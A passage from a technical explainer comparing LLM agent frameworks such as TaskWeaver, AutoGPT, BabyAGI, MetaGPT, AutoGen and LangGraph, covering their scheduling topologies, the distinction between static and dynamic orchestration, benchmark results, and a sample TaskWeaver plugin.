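Developers who don't want the model to write free-form code can choose a plugin-only mode, in which the model can only call plugins marked for this mode. According to TaskWeaver's *plugin only* documentation, plugin arguments must be text, numbers or true/false values. Amy's second step could not run in this mode because anomaly_detection takes the whole table as a data frame. Plugin-only mode is essentially ordinary tool calling, with results that go back to the model as text. It is safer because the model doesn't write its own code, which is the main feature of the code-first design.

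Another optional feature lets TaskWeaver learn from earlier conversations. According to Microsoft, a developer turns it on separately for the Planner and the Code Generator. When a conversation has gone well, the user types /save, and TaskWeaver stores it in a folder called "experience". If a similar request comes in later, TaskWeaver adds the relevant experience to the prompt. If Amy saved the conversation in which she confirmed the column names, the Planner might not need to ask her again.

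Unlike AutoGPT Classic, TaskWeaver stores only what the user chooses to keep, so the quality of its memory depends on the user's judgement. A saved conversation with a subtle mistake becomes a bad example, and the AutoGPT tests on household tasks showed that a weaker model readily follows bad advice.

### The designers' own tests

Qiao and colleagues tested TaskWeaver with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four sets of tasks. The first has 23 cases that they wrote themselves. The second is 816 cases from DS-1000, a collection of coding problems that use Python's data libraries. The third, InfiAgent-DABench, has 258 cases with questions about data files, and the fourth, DSEval, tests data-science agents. The scores are normalised, so 1 means the system earned every available point. One language model played the user and another did the grading.

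| TaskWeaver's backbone model | Own cases | DS-1000 | InfiAgent-DABench | DSEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four. It scored about twice as high on the designers' own cases and on DSEval, and about a quarter higher on InfiAgent-DABench. The choice of backbone model also mattered greatly in the AutoGPT tests.

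The tests provide much less evidence about TaskWeaver itself. Qiao and colleagues ran no other framework on these tasks, so the scores can't show whether writing code works better than passing text between tools, or whether two-phase planning helps. Both models are now long out of date, and a current model could score very differently in the same framework. Other researchers later compared TaskWeaver with AutoGen and MetaGPT.

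The most prominent score, 0.87 on the designers' own cases, is also the least certain. The paper also gives it as 0.85, but that difference is less than half a case out of 23. The small number of cases matters more. If every case counted simply as a pass or a fail, 0.87 would mean 20 passes out of 23, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.95. The designers also chose the cases, and they had good reason to choose the kind of work they had built TaskWeaver to do. On DS-1000, which has far more cases and comes from outside the project, TaskWeaver scored 0.60 with GPT-4.

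### An archived project

Microsoft has stopped developing TaskWeaver. The owner archived its GitHub repository on 23 March 2026, according to a notice there. Anyone can still download and copy the code, but the repository is now read-only and no longer accepts changes or bug reports. An earlier copy of the page for liqul's security fix gives the archive date as 5 February 2026, so the owner probably archived the repository in February, reopened it and archived it again in March.

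Development continued for a little over two years after the release on 30 November 2023. In July 2024 the developers adapted TaskWeaver to smaller models that run on a user's own computer. They added an experimental reasoning role called Recepta in January 2025 and image input for the Planner in March 2025. According to a listing by Enterprise DNA, the last packaged version on GitHub was an alpha release from May 2024. The listing still showed the repository as archived in November 2026.

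The security fixes of late January 2026 came just over a week before the first archive date. On 3 February liqul also copied them to a separate repository, TaskWeaver-Plus. People who still use the original have to turn on code verification themselves, and they can no longer expect Microsoft to close any remaining gaps in it.

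## How do the frameworks arrange and schedule their agents?

AutoGPT Classic passes every step back to the same agent, while TaskWeaver's Planner hands work to other roles and collects their results. These are two scheduling topologies. A topology consists of a directed graph and a rule that determines which node runs next. Each node is an agent or some other step, and each arrow shows who passes work to whom.

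*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (Ismayilov, 2026) defines a workflow as a graph G = (A, E), where A is the set of agents and E is the set of arrows between them. An arrow from a to b means that b needs a's output and can't start until a has finished. The set pred(b) contains every agent with an arrow to b. The simplest scheduling rule lets b run as soon as every agent in pred(b) has finished.

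Ismayilov's graphs contain no cycles, although most agent systems loop. The definition still works for a single run because each call in a run happens only once. For example, a debate between two agents over r rounds is a cycle in the design, but Ismayilov unrolls it into a chain of 2r steps.

Suppose a system has to write a short note about a company, and the work splits into six sub-tasks:

| Sub-task | What it does | What it needs |
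|---|---|---|
| Report | Finds the company's latest annual report | Nothing |
| Revenue | Extracts five years of revenue | Report |
| Staff | Extracts staff numbers for the same years | Report |
| News | Searches for news about the risks in the report | Report |
| Chart | Plots revenue per employee | Revenue, staff |
| Note | Writes the note | Chart, news |

In Ismayilov's terms, this graph has a depth of 3, which is the number of arrows on the longest path (report, revenue, chart, note). Its width is also 3, because the revenue, staff and news sub-tasks are on the same level and all become ready when the report arrives.

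### One agent in a loop

AutoGPT Classic's graph has a single node with an arrow back to itself, so the same agent always runs next. The model sets the order of the work by choosing one command per cycle. It would do the six sub-tasks one after another, with no need to wait for several results at once.

One history records all the work, so the agent that plots the chart may still have the revenue figures and how it found them in its context. This advantage shrinks as the history grows. According to AutoGPT's *Built-in Components*, which covers a later version than the 2023 code, the prompt by default contains the last four cycles in full and a summary of the earlier ones in at most 1,024 tokens.

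The model still ends a run itself, using a command named "finish". In this later version, the prompt includes the remaining budget for model calls, and a "watchdog" component checks for loops and can switch from the cheaper model to the stronger one. AutoGPT includes a warning that the program may still run forever in continuous mode. The program saves the agent's state when it stops, so the user can resume the run later.

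Classic's newer code may go beyond this pattern. *AutoGPT 子 Agent 派生架构重构* (蔡, 2026), a Chinese-language blog post about the repository, reports that developers have added a way for an agent to create sub-agents and explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. AutoGPT's own user guide still describes a program that runs a single agent.

### A task queue

BabyAGI keeps its list of tasks outside the model. Nakajima's April 2023 README for BabyAGI describes a script that repeats these steps:

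1. Take the first task off the list.
2. Send it, along with the overall objective, to an "execution agent", which returns a result.
3. Store the result in a vector database, so that later tasks can retrieve it.
4. Give the result and the current list to a "task creation agent", which proposes new tasks.
5. Have a "prioritisation agent" put the list in a new order.

Each of these agents is a Python function that sends a prompt to a model. Every task therefore takes three model calls, two of them for coordination. The company note would take at least 18 calls, and more if the creation agent added any tasks.

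The list shows the user what work remains, whereas AutoGPT Classic had only the plan that the model rewrote in each reply. But the list is numbered, with no arrows between the tasks. Belcic and Stryker write in *What is BabyAGI?*, an IBM explainer, that the prioritisation agent takes dependencies into account, but these affect only the order in which the model lists the tasks. If the model puts the chart ahead of the staff numbers, nothing in the steps above makes the chart wait for them. The script also runs one task at a time, even though three of the sub-tasks could run together.

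The creation agent determines whether the list ever empties. Suppose the list starts with q tasks and each completed task adds g new ones on average. After n tasks, the expected length is q + n(g − 1). With q = 1 and g = 0.8, the list runs out after about five tasks, or 15 model calls. If g is 1 or more, as when the model always adds a follow-up task, the expected length never falls. Belcic and Stryker write that the loop ends when no tasks remain or when another end condition applies, but the README describes an infinite loop, and in it Nakajima warns that running the script continuously can lead to high API usage.

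### A hub with specialists

TaskWeaver's graph is a star with the Planner in the middle. After each reply, the Planner chooses which role to call next. For the company note, it might send the searches to a web-search role, and the extraction and chart to the Code Interpreter.

Qiao and colleagues note that independent sub-tasks could run in parallel. But in the workflow they describe, the Planner hands over one step and waits for the result before choosing the next. TaskWeaver can serve several users at once, each in a separate session, but this doesn't speed up any single request.

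TaskWeaver routes messages between its agents through the Planner, which makes errors fairly easy to trace. A session is divided into rounds. Each round starts with a user's request and stops when the Planner answers or asks the user for more information. Within a round, every message between the Planner and another role is a "post", which can carry attachments such as the generated code and its execution log. If a chart is wrong, a developer can read the posts in order and find the instruction or program that caused the mistake.

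The Planner still has to relay information between the roles, and the Code Interpreter has to guess any detail that the Planner leaves out.

### An assembly line of roles

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, arranged their agents like the staff of a software company. They borrowed the idea of standard operating procedures, the written rules that companies use to divide up work and to define what each person has to deliver. A request goes through five roles:

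1. The Product Manager writes a requirements document, with user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants to do) and a pool of requirements.
2. The Architect turns it into a design, with a list of files, data structures, interfaces and a diagram of how the parts call one another.
3. The Project Manager divides the design into coding tasks.
4. The Engineer writes the code.
5. The QA Engineer writes tests for it.

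Each role has a prompt that states its goal and constraints, and a set format for its output. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation between agents to the telephone game, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. They also wanted to prevent small talk, such as one agent asking another whether it has had lunch.

The roles publish their documents in a shared message pool instead of sending them directly to one another, and each role subscribes to the kinds of documents it needs. The Architect, for example, subscribes to the requirements document but can ignore the test reports. Sending each of the five roles' documents to every later role would take 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 messages, while the pool holds five documents. Each role still has to read the documents it needs, so the pool simplifies the connections more than it saves tokens.

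A role acts only after everything it depends on has arrived in the pool. Ismayilov's graphs follow the same rule, which would let two roles work at once if neither needed the other's output. The software procedure makes little use of this because each role builds on the previous role's work, and Hong and colleagues describe the agents as working in sequence.

In a line like this, an early mistake can affect everything after it. If each of the five roles did its part correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, and no one fixed earlier mistakes, the line would succeed only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. MetaGPT's main defence is at the coding stage, where the Engineer writes and runs unit tests and repairs the code, with at most three retries. This catches code that crashes or fails its tests, but it is unlikely to catch a wrong requirement, since the Engineer works from the same requirements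 document. The documents make it easier for a person to find the stage where the mistake began.

MetaGPT's line of agents stops by itself after the last role, but it goes through the same stages whatever the request. When Wu and colleagues gave it maths problems, it started developing software and usually didn't solve them.

### A group conversation

When an AutoGen agent receives a message, it automatically generates a reply and returns it to the sender, unless a stopping condition applies. The reply can come from a model, from running code or from a person. This rule is enough to schedule two agents. An assistant writes code, a "user proxy" runs it and returns the output, and the two alternate until one of them stops. Wu and colleagues point out that this needs no separate module to control the flow.

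In a larger group, AutoGen's GroupChatManager repeatedly selects a speaker, asks that agent for a reply and broadcasts the reply to the others. Wu and colleagues tested a group with a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor. One task was to calculate the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the last 30 days and selling them at the highest, and save the result in a file. The manager might select the engineer to write the program, the critic to review it, the engineer again to correct it and the executor to run it.

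The manager chooses the next speaker by calling a model with a prompt that frames the choice as a role-play. Wu and colleagues compared this with a plainer prompt that lists the roles, the chat history and the next speaker's task. Using GPT-4, the group solved 11 of 12 tasks with the role-play prompt and 8 with the plainer one, while a two-agent chat solved 9. These differences are too small to show which prompt is better. Wu and colleagues write that the role-play prompt led to fewer model calls, but their table shows an average of 4.5 calls per task with that prompt and 4 with the plainer one.

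The two-agent chat failed to end properly on three of the 12 tasks with GPT-4 and on nine with GPT-3.5, whereas the group chats always ended. In one example, the two agents ended up repeating themselves.

The group shares one conversation, so every agent knows what the others have written. Each turn by an agent that uses a model takes one call to select the speaker and another to write the reply. Both calls read the history, so selection roughly doubles the number of input tokens. The agents speak one at a time, so a group chat doesn't do independent work in parallel. The transcript shows who wrote what, but a developer has to examine the selection calls to find out why an agent never got a turn.

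AutoGen can also build other topologies, because an agent can hold a conversation with a third agent before it replies. In a supply-chain application, the agents' conversations form a hub around a "Commander", which sends the user's question to a "Writer", has a "Safeguard" check the resulting code, runs the code and returns any errors to the Writer.

### An explicit graph with shared state

In LangGraph, the developer defines the graph directly. The *Graph API overview* from LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, describes a graph in terms of state, nodes and edges. The state is a shared record of the application's data. A node is a function that reads the state, does work that can include calling a model or running ordinary code, and returns an update. An edge leads from one node to the next, either always or only under a condition.

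LangGraph's scheduling rule comes from Pregel, Google's system for computing on very large graphs. According to LangChain, when a node finishes, it sends messages along its edges, and the nodes that receive them run in the next round, or "super-step". Nodes in the same super-step run in parallel, and the next super-step starts only when all of them have finished. The run ends when no node has a message to act on. Because a graph may contain loops, the developer can set a recursion limit to stop a run that goes on too long.

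Parallel nodes can make conflicting updates when they write to the same part of the state. Developers can prevent this by adding a reducer, a function that merges the updates, for instance by appending each one to a list. LangChain recommends a reducer for any field that several nodes write. In the company note, the revenue, staff and news nodes might all add to a list of sources, so that list would need one.

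LangGraph also lets a node set part of the schedule during the run. Its Send feature starts as many parallel copies of a node as the data requires, such as one for each news article. Its Command feature updates the state and sets the next node in one step.

Microsoft Agent Framework calls its nodes executors. Microsoft describes them as agents or pieces of custom logic that receive messages, do their work and send messages on. Edges can be direct, conditional, fan-out (one executor to several) or fan-in (several to one), and a fan-in target waits for all its sources, according to codehalwell's *Microsoft Agent Framework*, a third-party guide. With the six executors already defined, the connections for the company note need only three lines:

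```python
builder.add_fan_out_edges(report, [revenue, staff, news])
builder.add_fan_in_edges([revenue, staff], chart)
builder.add_fan_in_edges([chart, news], note)
```

The framework checks the graph when the developer builds the workflow, before any model runs. According to Microsoft, it checks that connected executors use compatible message types, that every executor can be reached from the start, and that no edge appears twice. The framework then runs the graph in supersteps, as LangGraph does, and reports what happens as a stream of events.

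Jesse Liberty's *Nodes & Edges in Microsoft Agent Framework* argues that keeping the work in executors and the routing in edges makes orchestration explicit and easier to test. This is reasonable for ordinary code, but routing can be harder to predict when its conditions depend on a model's output. The developer also has to foresee the routes the work may take.

An explicit graph can reproduce the other topologies. Ravi Chaganti's *Workflow fundamentals in Microsoft Agent Framework* explains that the framework's five ready-made patterns all use the same executors, edges, events and supersteps. The patterns are sequential, concurrent, handoff, group chat and "magentic", in which a manager agent plans and assigns the work. The AutoGPT Platform also uses an explicit graph, with blocks as its nodes.

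### The company note in three arrangements

To estimate how long a sub-task takes, Ismayilov adds up the model's time and the tools' time:

T = φ + o/ρ + Σ ℓn

Here φ is the delay before the model's first token, o is the number of tokens it writes and ρ is its speed in tokens per second. For each tool, ℓ is the time per use and n is the number of uses. Suppose the model starts after 1 second and writes 60 tokens per second. A sub-task with 600 tokens of output and two tool calls of 4.5 seconds each then takes 1 + 10 + 9 = 20 seconds. Suppose each of the six sub-tasks takes this long and uses one model call. Suppose also that a call purely for coordination writes 240 tokens, which takes 5 seconds.

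In a single loop, the model chooses the next step in the same call that does the work, so choosing needs no extra call. The six sub-tasks take 120 seconds, and a final call to declare the task finished takes 5 more, for a total of 125.

In a sequential hub, the Planner makes one call before each of the six sub-tasks and one more to write the answer. These seven calls add 35 seconds, for a total of 155 seconds.

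A scheduler that runs independent steps in parallel finishes the report at 20 seconds, the revenue, staff and news sub-tasks together at 40, the chart at 60 and the note at 80. It needs no coordination calls if the developer has drawn the graph, but having a model draw it first adds one call and 5 seconds.

| Arrangement | Calls for the work | Calls for coordination | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
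| Single loop | 6 | 1 | 125 s |
| Hub, in sequence | 6 | 7 | 155 s |
| Parallel graph drawn by a developer | 6 | 0 | 80 s |
| Parallel graph drawn by a model | 6 | 1 | 85 s |

Running three sub-tasks at once cuts the total time from 120 seconds to 80, because the report, revenue, chart and note sub-tasks still have to run one after another. If every sub-task takes t seconds and the graph has depth d, the total time can't fall below (d + 1)t, however many agents the system has. The parallel scheduler could finish the six sub-tasks in 20 seconds if they were independent, but would take the full 120 if each one needed the one before it.

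The hub is slow here mainly because it runs sub-tasks one at a time. A Planner that sent out the revenue, staff and news sub-tasks together would need four rounds of work and five calls of its own, for a total of 11 calls and 105 seconds. TaskWeaver would instead save calls by merging steps. If the Code Interpreter could handle revenue, staff and the chart in one program, the plan would have four steps and take nine calls.

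Super-steps can waste some of the time that parallel work saves. Suppose the news search takes 50 seconds and everything else still takes 20. The chart needs only the revenue and staff figures, which are ready at 40 seconds. A scheduler that starts each node as soon as its inputs arrive would finish the chart at 60 seconds, the news search at 70 and the note at 90. With super-steps, the chart can't start until the news search ends at 70, so the chart finishes at 90 and the note at 110.

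### Context and errors in the same example

The parallel graph also reads fewer tokens. Suppose every call starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions, and each sub-task's result adds 500 tokens to every later call that includes it. The loop's seven calls read 17,500 tokens in total, because each one includes the whole history. The graph's six calls read 9,500, because each one includes only its predecessors' results.

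The drawback of reading less is that the revenue and staff nodes don't have access to each other's results. If one uses financial years and the other uses calendar years, the chart will divide figures from different periods. An agent in a loop has the revenue table in its context when it looks for the staff numbers, so it may detect the mismatch. In the graph, the developer has to prevent it, either by having the report node write the correct years into the shared state or by adding a node that checks the two sets of figures before the chart is made.

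If the mistake gets through, it is easier to find in the graph. The chart has two inputs, so a developer can check each one and then the node that produced it. In the loop, any earlier step could have influenced the chart, including an abandoned search that the model has since contradicted.

### Seven systems compared

Several of these projects have changed considerably since 2023, so the entries apply only to the versions in the first column.

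| System and version | Pattern | Parallel work | Shared state | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT Classic (last documented version) | Single loop | No | Action history, with older steps in summary | Model's "finish" command, the user, or an optional cycle limit |
| BabyAGI (original script, April 2023) | Task queue | No | Task list and a database of results | None in the README, which describes an infinite loop |
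| TaskWeaver (design in the original paper) | Hub with specialists | Between users' sessions, not between steps | Conversation memory and Python variables | Planner replies to the user |
| MetaGPT (2023 paper) | Assembly line | Not in the software procedure | Message pool with subscriptions | Last role finishes; at most three retries for code |
| AutoGen group chat (2023 paper, v0.1.1) | Group conversation | No, one speaker at a time | Messages broadcast to all agents | "TERMINATE" message or a reply limit |
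| LangGraph (current Graph API) | Explicit graph | Yes, within a super-step | State, with reducers to merge updates | No messages left, or the recursion limit |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (2026 workflows) | Explicit graph | Yes, within a superstep | Typed messages between executors | No messages left |

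## What makes a workflow static or dynamic?

A developer or a model could draw the parallel graph for the company note, and both versions had the same steps and arrows. The scheduling topology therefore can't show whether a workflow is static or dynamic, because that depends on how the graph was created.

A static workflow has steps and connections that a developer or an earlier search fixes before the run. In dynamic orchestration, a model chooses or changes the steps during the run. A run starts when the request arrives, so a plan that a model writes for one request counts as dynamic, even if it never changes afterwards.

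### Who, when and what

The two words are hard to use because they run together three questions:

- **Who chooses the steps?** A developer can write them down, a search algorithm can find them by trial and error, or a model can pick them.
- **When?** The choice can come before deployment, once per request before the work starts, or during the work, after some results are in.
- **What may change?** It could be the order of the steps, the roles, the prompts or the tools.

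The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, a search algorithm can produce a workflow that then stays fixed, while a developer's code can respond to results during a run. A model can also write new instructions for every step while the order of the roles stays the same.

Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of 77 works, turned two of the questions into scales. Their scale for "when" has three values: offline (before deployment), pre-execution (once per request) and in-execution (during the work). Their scale for "what" measures how much of the structure can vary once a request arrives:

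- None: the structure stays as it is.
- Select: the system switches parts of a larger fixed graph on or off. Adaptive Graph Pruning, for instance, starts with every agent connected to every other and removes the agents and links that a task doesn't seem to need.
- Generate: the system builds a new graph for the request before the work starts.
- Edit: the system adds, removes or reconnects steps while the work is going on.

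In the survey's main tables, every method that settles its structure offline has the value "none" on the other scale, and every method that decides during the work has the value "edit". Neither scale records who chooses the structure. Yue and colleagues count a workflow as static if nobody can change it after deployment, whether a search algorithm found it or a person drew it.

### Template, graph and trace

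Yue and colleagues also separate three things that people often call "the workflow". The template is the part that a system reuses from one request to the next. They write it as

Ḡ = (V, E, Φ, Σ, A)

where V is the set of steps, E the set of arrows, Φ the settings of each step (such as its prompt, model and tools), Σ the rule for scheduling or routing, and A the set of changes the system is allowed to make. The realised graph is the structure that one particular run uses. The trace is the record of what happened when that graph ran:

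τ = (s_1, a_1, o_1, c_1), …, (s_T, a_T, o_T, c_T)

At each step t, it holds the state s, the action a, the resulting observation o, and the cost c in tokens, time or money.

Suppose the template for the company note has six sub-tasks plus an optional one, which searches for news under the company's former name if the first search finds nothing. The realised graph has six steps for a company that has always had the same name, but seven for one that changed its name last year and whose first search came back empty. The trace of the second run would contain the empty search, the follow-up search, any calls repeated after timing out, and the number of tokens each call used.

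This workflow is static, although the two runs took different steps, because the developer wrote both the optional step and its condition into the template. Logs alone are therefore poor evidence of whether a workflow is static or dynamic. One static template can produce different steps for different requests, and a model that plans freely can happen to produce the same steps twice. Classifying a system requires looking at its template. In a system that builds a new workflow for every request, the template may contain little more than a list of permitted operations and a policy for combining them.

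The separation also shows where differences between runs come from. Yue and colleagues describe the aim of workflow design as making this average as large as possible:

E_x [ E_{G|x} [ E_{τ|G,x} [ R − λC ] ] ]

Here R is the quality of the result, C its cost and λ the weight given to cost. The outer average is over requests x, the middle one over the graphs G that a system might use for each request, and the inner one over the traces that each graph might produce. A fixed workflow without branches has only one graph, so the middle average disappears, and repeated runs on a request differ only in execution. If a model builds the graph, repeated runs can also differ in structure. Yue and colleagues want researchers to report how much the structure varies when the same request is repeated or reworded.

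### A function or a sample

Let s_t be the state at step t, which includes the request and all the results so far, and let x_{t+1} be the next step. In a static workflow,

x_{t+1} = f(s_t)

where f is a rule in the developer's code. The same state always leads to the same next step, and anyone can read the rule beforehand. In dynamic orchestration,

x_{t+1} ~ π(· | s_t)

where π is a model and the sign ~ means that the step is a sample from the probabilities the model gives to the possible steps. The same state can lead to different steps on different occasions. Turning the model's randomness down to zero would make its choices more repeatable, but it wouldn't turn π into f, because there would still be no written rule to read.

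The function f depends on the state, so a static workflow can react to events. For example, Yue and colleagues classify a rule that retries a failed retrieval once as static because the developer wrote it in advance.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DyFlow*, give a concrete case of sampling. Their system has a "designer", a model trained to plan, and an "executor", a model that carries out the plan. At each stage the designer reads a summary of the state and writes a small graph G_t for the next subgoal:

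G_t ~ π_θ(· | summary(s_t))

where θ stands for the designer's trained parameters. The executor runs this graph, the program adds the results and any errors to the state, and the designer plans again. The run ends when the designer stops it, when it reaches a limit on the number of stages, or when an error makes it impossible to continue. DyFlow's graphs have no conditional arrows. When a conventional workflow would need an if-statement or a loop, the designer looks at the latest results and decides whether to go on, revise the plan, go back or stop.

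### Graphs with branches

A fixed graph with branches lies between the two formulas when a model picks the branch. AutoGPT's *AI Condition Block* is a simple example. The user writes a condition in ordinary language, such as "the input is an error message or refusal", and a model judges whether it is true. The data then goes down the "yes" path or the "no" path, and the user has drawn both. The choice is a sample, but only from a short list:

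x_{t+1} ~ π(· | s_t), with x_{t+1} in N(x_t)

N(x_t) is the set of steps the developer has connected to the current one. If the set contains only one step, the model has no choice to make and the workflow is static. If it contains every tool and agent, it doesn't restrict the model's choice and the orchestration is dynamic.

The size of this set affects whether a developer can test every route. A graph with three yes/no branches and no loops has at most 2³ = 8 routes, and a developer can test them all. AutoGPT's prompt in 2023 listed 20 commands. Over ten cycles, the model could produce 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences of command names, and each command could also have different arguments.

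The formulas separate static from dynamic workflows only if the model call that picks the next step counts as part of the choice. AutoGPT Classic, for example, uses ordinary code to read the command in the model's reply and run it. If that reply counted as part of the state, the next step would be a function of the state, and every agent would be static.

The boundary between static and dynamic workflows isn't sharp. Yue and colleagues treat a branch that the developer wrote in advance as static, but they list QualityFlow, a system for writing programs, among the methods that edit their structure during the run. QualityFlow keeps most of its structure fixed, and a model that checks quality decides whether to submit the program, clarify the problem, go back or continue. One could just as well call that a fixed graph with a model-chosen branch. Yue and colleagues say they meant their scales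 to clear up common ambiguities, not to be a rigid system of categories. It is most useful to describe such a system as having static routes that a model chooses among.

### Six hard cases

| System | Who chooses the steps | When | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT's software procedure | Developer | Before deployment | Text of the documents and code | Roles and their order |
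| AFlow | Search algorithm | Before deployment | Results of each step | The workflow it found |
| AutoGPT Platform with an AI Condition block | User draws the routes, model picks one | Before the run, then at the branch | Route through the graph | Blocks and connections |
| AutoGen group chat | Model picks the next speaker | During the run | Order and number of turns | Agents and their prompts |
| TaskWeaver | Model (the Planner) | Per request, with revisions during the run | Sub-tasks, code, plugins in the prompt | Roles, and the Planner's place between them |
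| DyFlow | Model (the designer) | During the run | Subgoals, operations, connections, instructions | Types of operation, limit on stages |

A workflow can be static even when a model writes its content. In MetaGPT's software procedure, a model writes different requirements, design and code for each request, but the roles and their order are fixed. The Project Manager always follows the Architect, whatever the Architect's document contains.

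**AFlow** designs a workflow automatically, but does so before it handles any requests. It searches for a good way to combine building blocks, such as a model call that generates an answer or one that reviews it. A language model suggests variations, and AFlow scores each one by running it on example tasks. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore the promising variations further. AFlow then uses the best workflow unchanged for every request, so Yue and colleagues class it as offline with no later change. Wang and colleagues agree that the workflow stays fixed during execution.

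FlowReasoner uses a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to write a new workflow for each request. Both FlowReasoner and AFlow need a lot of computation before deployment, but AFlow's search produces a finished workflow, while FlowReasoner's training produces a model that writes workflows. AFlow is therefore static and FlowReasoner is dynamic.

**The AutoGPT Platform** is static by default. AutoGPT describes an agent on the Platform as "essentially an automated workflow that you design". An AI Condition block adds a choice between two routes. Agent mode goes much further by putting dynamic orchestration inside one block of a static graph.

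**AutoGen** can't have a single label, because developers use it to build different kinds of systems. Its two-agent chat follows a fixed rule, while a model picks the speakers in a group chat. Wu and colleagues describe two further ways to make a conversation dynamic. In the first, a developer writes a reply function that starts a side conversation with another agent, depending on the incoming message. That condition may be a plain rule in code, which would make it a static branch under the formulas above. In the second, a model decides whether to call a function that contacts another agent, so the orchestration is dynamic. Yue and colleagues avoid the problem by listing AutoGen as a reusable scaffold, separately from the methods they classify.

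**TaskWeaver**'s plan is dynamic because the Planner writes and revises it during the run, but its roles are static because they are defined beforehand. Qiao and colleagues also describe a feature that selects relevant plugins from a larger pool after the request arrives, so the tools in the prompt can vary by request.

TaskWeaver also produces small static workflows while it runs. Once the Code Generator has written a program, Python runs its operations in order without calling a model, and merging sub-tasks makes these workflows longer.

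DyFlow is the most flexible system in the table, although it still has fixed parts. Its designer writes new instructions for each operation but can only choose operations from a finite list of templates set by the developers.

### Earlier attempts to draw the line

In *A Taxonomy for Autonomous LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Architectures* (2023), Händler scored seven agent systems on 12 aspects, including how they break down goals, define roles and use tools, rather than giving each system a single label. The scores are levels of autonomy: 0 for static, where the system follows its developers' rules; 1 for adaptive, where agents can adjust things within a given structure; and 2 for self-organising. AutoGPT and MetaGPT both got a 2 for breaking down goals and a 0 for orchestration. None of the seven systems got a 2 for orchestration.

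AutoGPT's zero for orchestration describes the fixed cycle in which its model picked every command. Händler scored the choice of actions as a separate aspect, and AutoGPT got a 2 there. Both scores are reasonable, and together they are more informative than the label "dynamic". But a reader gets 12 numbers per system, all based on one researcher's reading of the documentation and code and his own trials.

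Händler also separated "who" from "when", but about the limits on a system's behaviour. He asked whether developers or users set those limits, and whether they do so before deployment, before the run or during it. The same two questions apply to the choice of steps.

In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* proposed a simpler distinction that many developers have since adopted. In a "workflow", models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an "agent", the model directs its own process and use of tools. The distinction is mainly about who controls the process, the developer through code or the model.

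Two of the five patterns that Anthropic lists as workflows are hard to classify on that basis. In "routing", a classifier, which may be a language model, sends each request to one of several specialised follow-up steps. This is the fixed graph with a model-chosen branch. In "orchestrator-workers", a central model breaks down the task, gives the parts to other models and combines their results. Anthropic notes that the subtasks are not predefined, because the orchestrator works them out from the request. This pattern is dynamic under Yue and colleagues' rule, but Anthropic can still call it a workflow because the outer sequence of splitting, delegating and combining is in the code. TaskWeaver would be just as hard to classify, because it has a fixed hub around a plan that a model writes and revises.

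In *Building effective agents*, a post about Anthropic's article, the software developer and blogger Willison praised the article for defining its terms and using them consistently. His main complaint about the word "agents" was that most people who use it assume everyone shares their definition. "Static" and "dynamic" have the same problem.

### The same systems under opposite labels

*Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) compares TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen. It describes TaskWeaver's workflow as "stateful and linear" and AutoGen's collaboration as "dynamic and interactive". Wang and colleagues (2025) instead class AutoGen and MetaGPT as static, and write that AutoGen runs its dialogues through "rigid communication graphs".

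Lu and colleagues distinguish workflows by whether the order in which the roles act can change. TaskWeaver always goes from planning to coding to execution, while AutoGen's agents can talk to each other in many patterns. TaskWeaver's workflow is "linear" in this sense, but its plan can still change. Lu and colleagues' outline of such systems includes a feedback loop that sends results and errors back to the planner so that it can refine the plan.

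Wang and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic workflows by when the plan can change. They call a system static if its developers fix the roles, order and rules of interaction in advance and it cannot revise its subgoals when something goes wrong. They acknowledge that AutoGen can retry failed actions, but they don't count a retry within a fixed number of rounds as a new plan. They consider AFlow too rigid for the same reason, even though a machine designed its workflow.

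Wang and colleagues' description fits AutoGen's two-agent chat but not its group chat. They could point out that the group chat manager picks a speaker but doesn't write or revise a plan. However, the agents can still change their approach through their messages to each other, so "rigid" is too strong.

Wu and colleagues instead call a system static if its topology stays the same whatever the input. They compare a system's topology across requests, whereas Wang and colleagues look at what happens within a run. Wu and colleagues label BabyAGI static because its three agents always act in the same order. But a model writes and reorders BabyAGI's task list, so the work those agents do is dynamic.

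Under Wang and colleagues' test, TaskWeaver would count as dynamic, because its Planner can revise its sub-tasks after any result, and AutoGen counts as static. Lu and colleagues label TaskWeaver static and AutoGen dynamic. Both groups understand how TaskWeaver works but define the terms differently, so a study that reports "dynamic" systems doing better than "static" ones could be using either definition.

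## What does it take to extend each framework?

Whether a developer or a model chooses the steps also matters when someone wants to add to a framework. The new part is useful only if the system turns to it at the right moment, and in a dynamic system this depends on how a model reads a description. A developer may want to add any of four things:

- a tool, such as a function that reads a sales database
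- an agent or role, such as a reviewer who checks the code
- a rule about the order of steps, such as looking up a table's column names before analysing it
- domain knowledge, such as a company's own definition of an anomaly

### Writing a TaskWeaver plugin

Take a function called query_sales, which returns a company's daily sales between two dates. In TaskWeaver it becomes a plugin made of two files. The first contains the Python code, where connect and read_sales stand for ordinary database code:

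```python
from taskweaver.plugin import Plugin, register_plugin

@register_plugin
class QuerySales(Plugin):
    db = None

    def __call__(self, start: str, end: str):
        if self.db is None:
            self.db = connect(self.config.get("db_path"))
        return read_sales(self.db, start, end)
```

The second file describes the plugin in YAML, a text format for settings:

```yaml
name: query_sales
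enabled: true
description: Return daily sales between two dates.
parameters:
  - name: start
    type: str
    required: true
    description: First day, written YYYY-MM-DD.
  - name: end
    type: str
    required: true
    description: Last day, written YYYY-MM-DD.
returns:
  - name: df
    type: pd.DataFrame
    description: One row per day, with columns date and value.
configurations:
  db_path: /data/sales.db
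```

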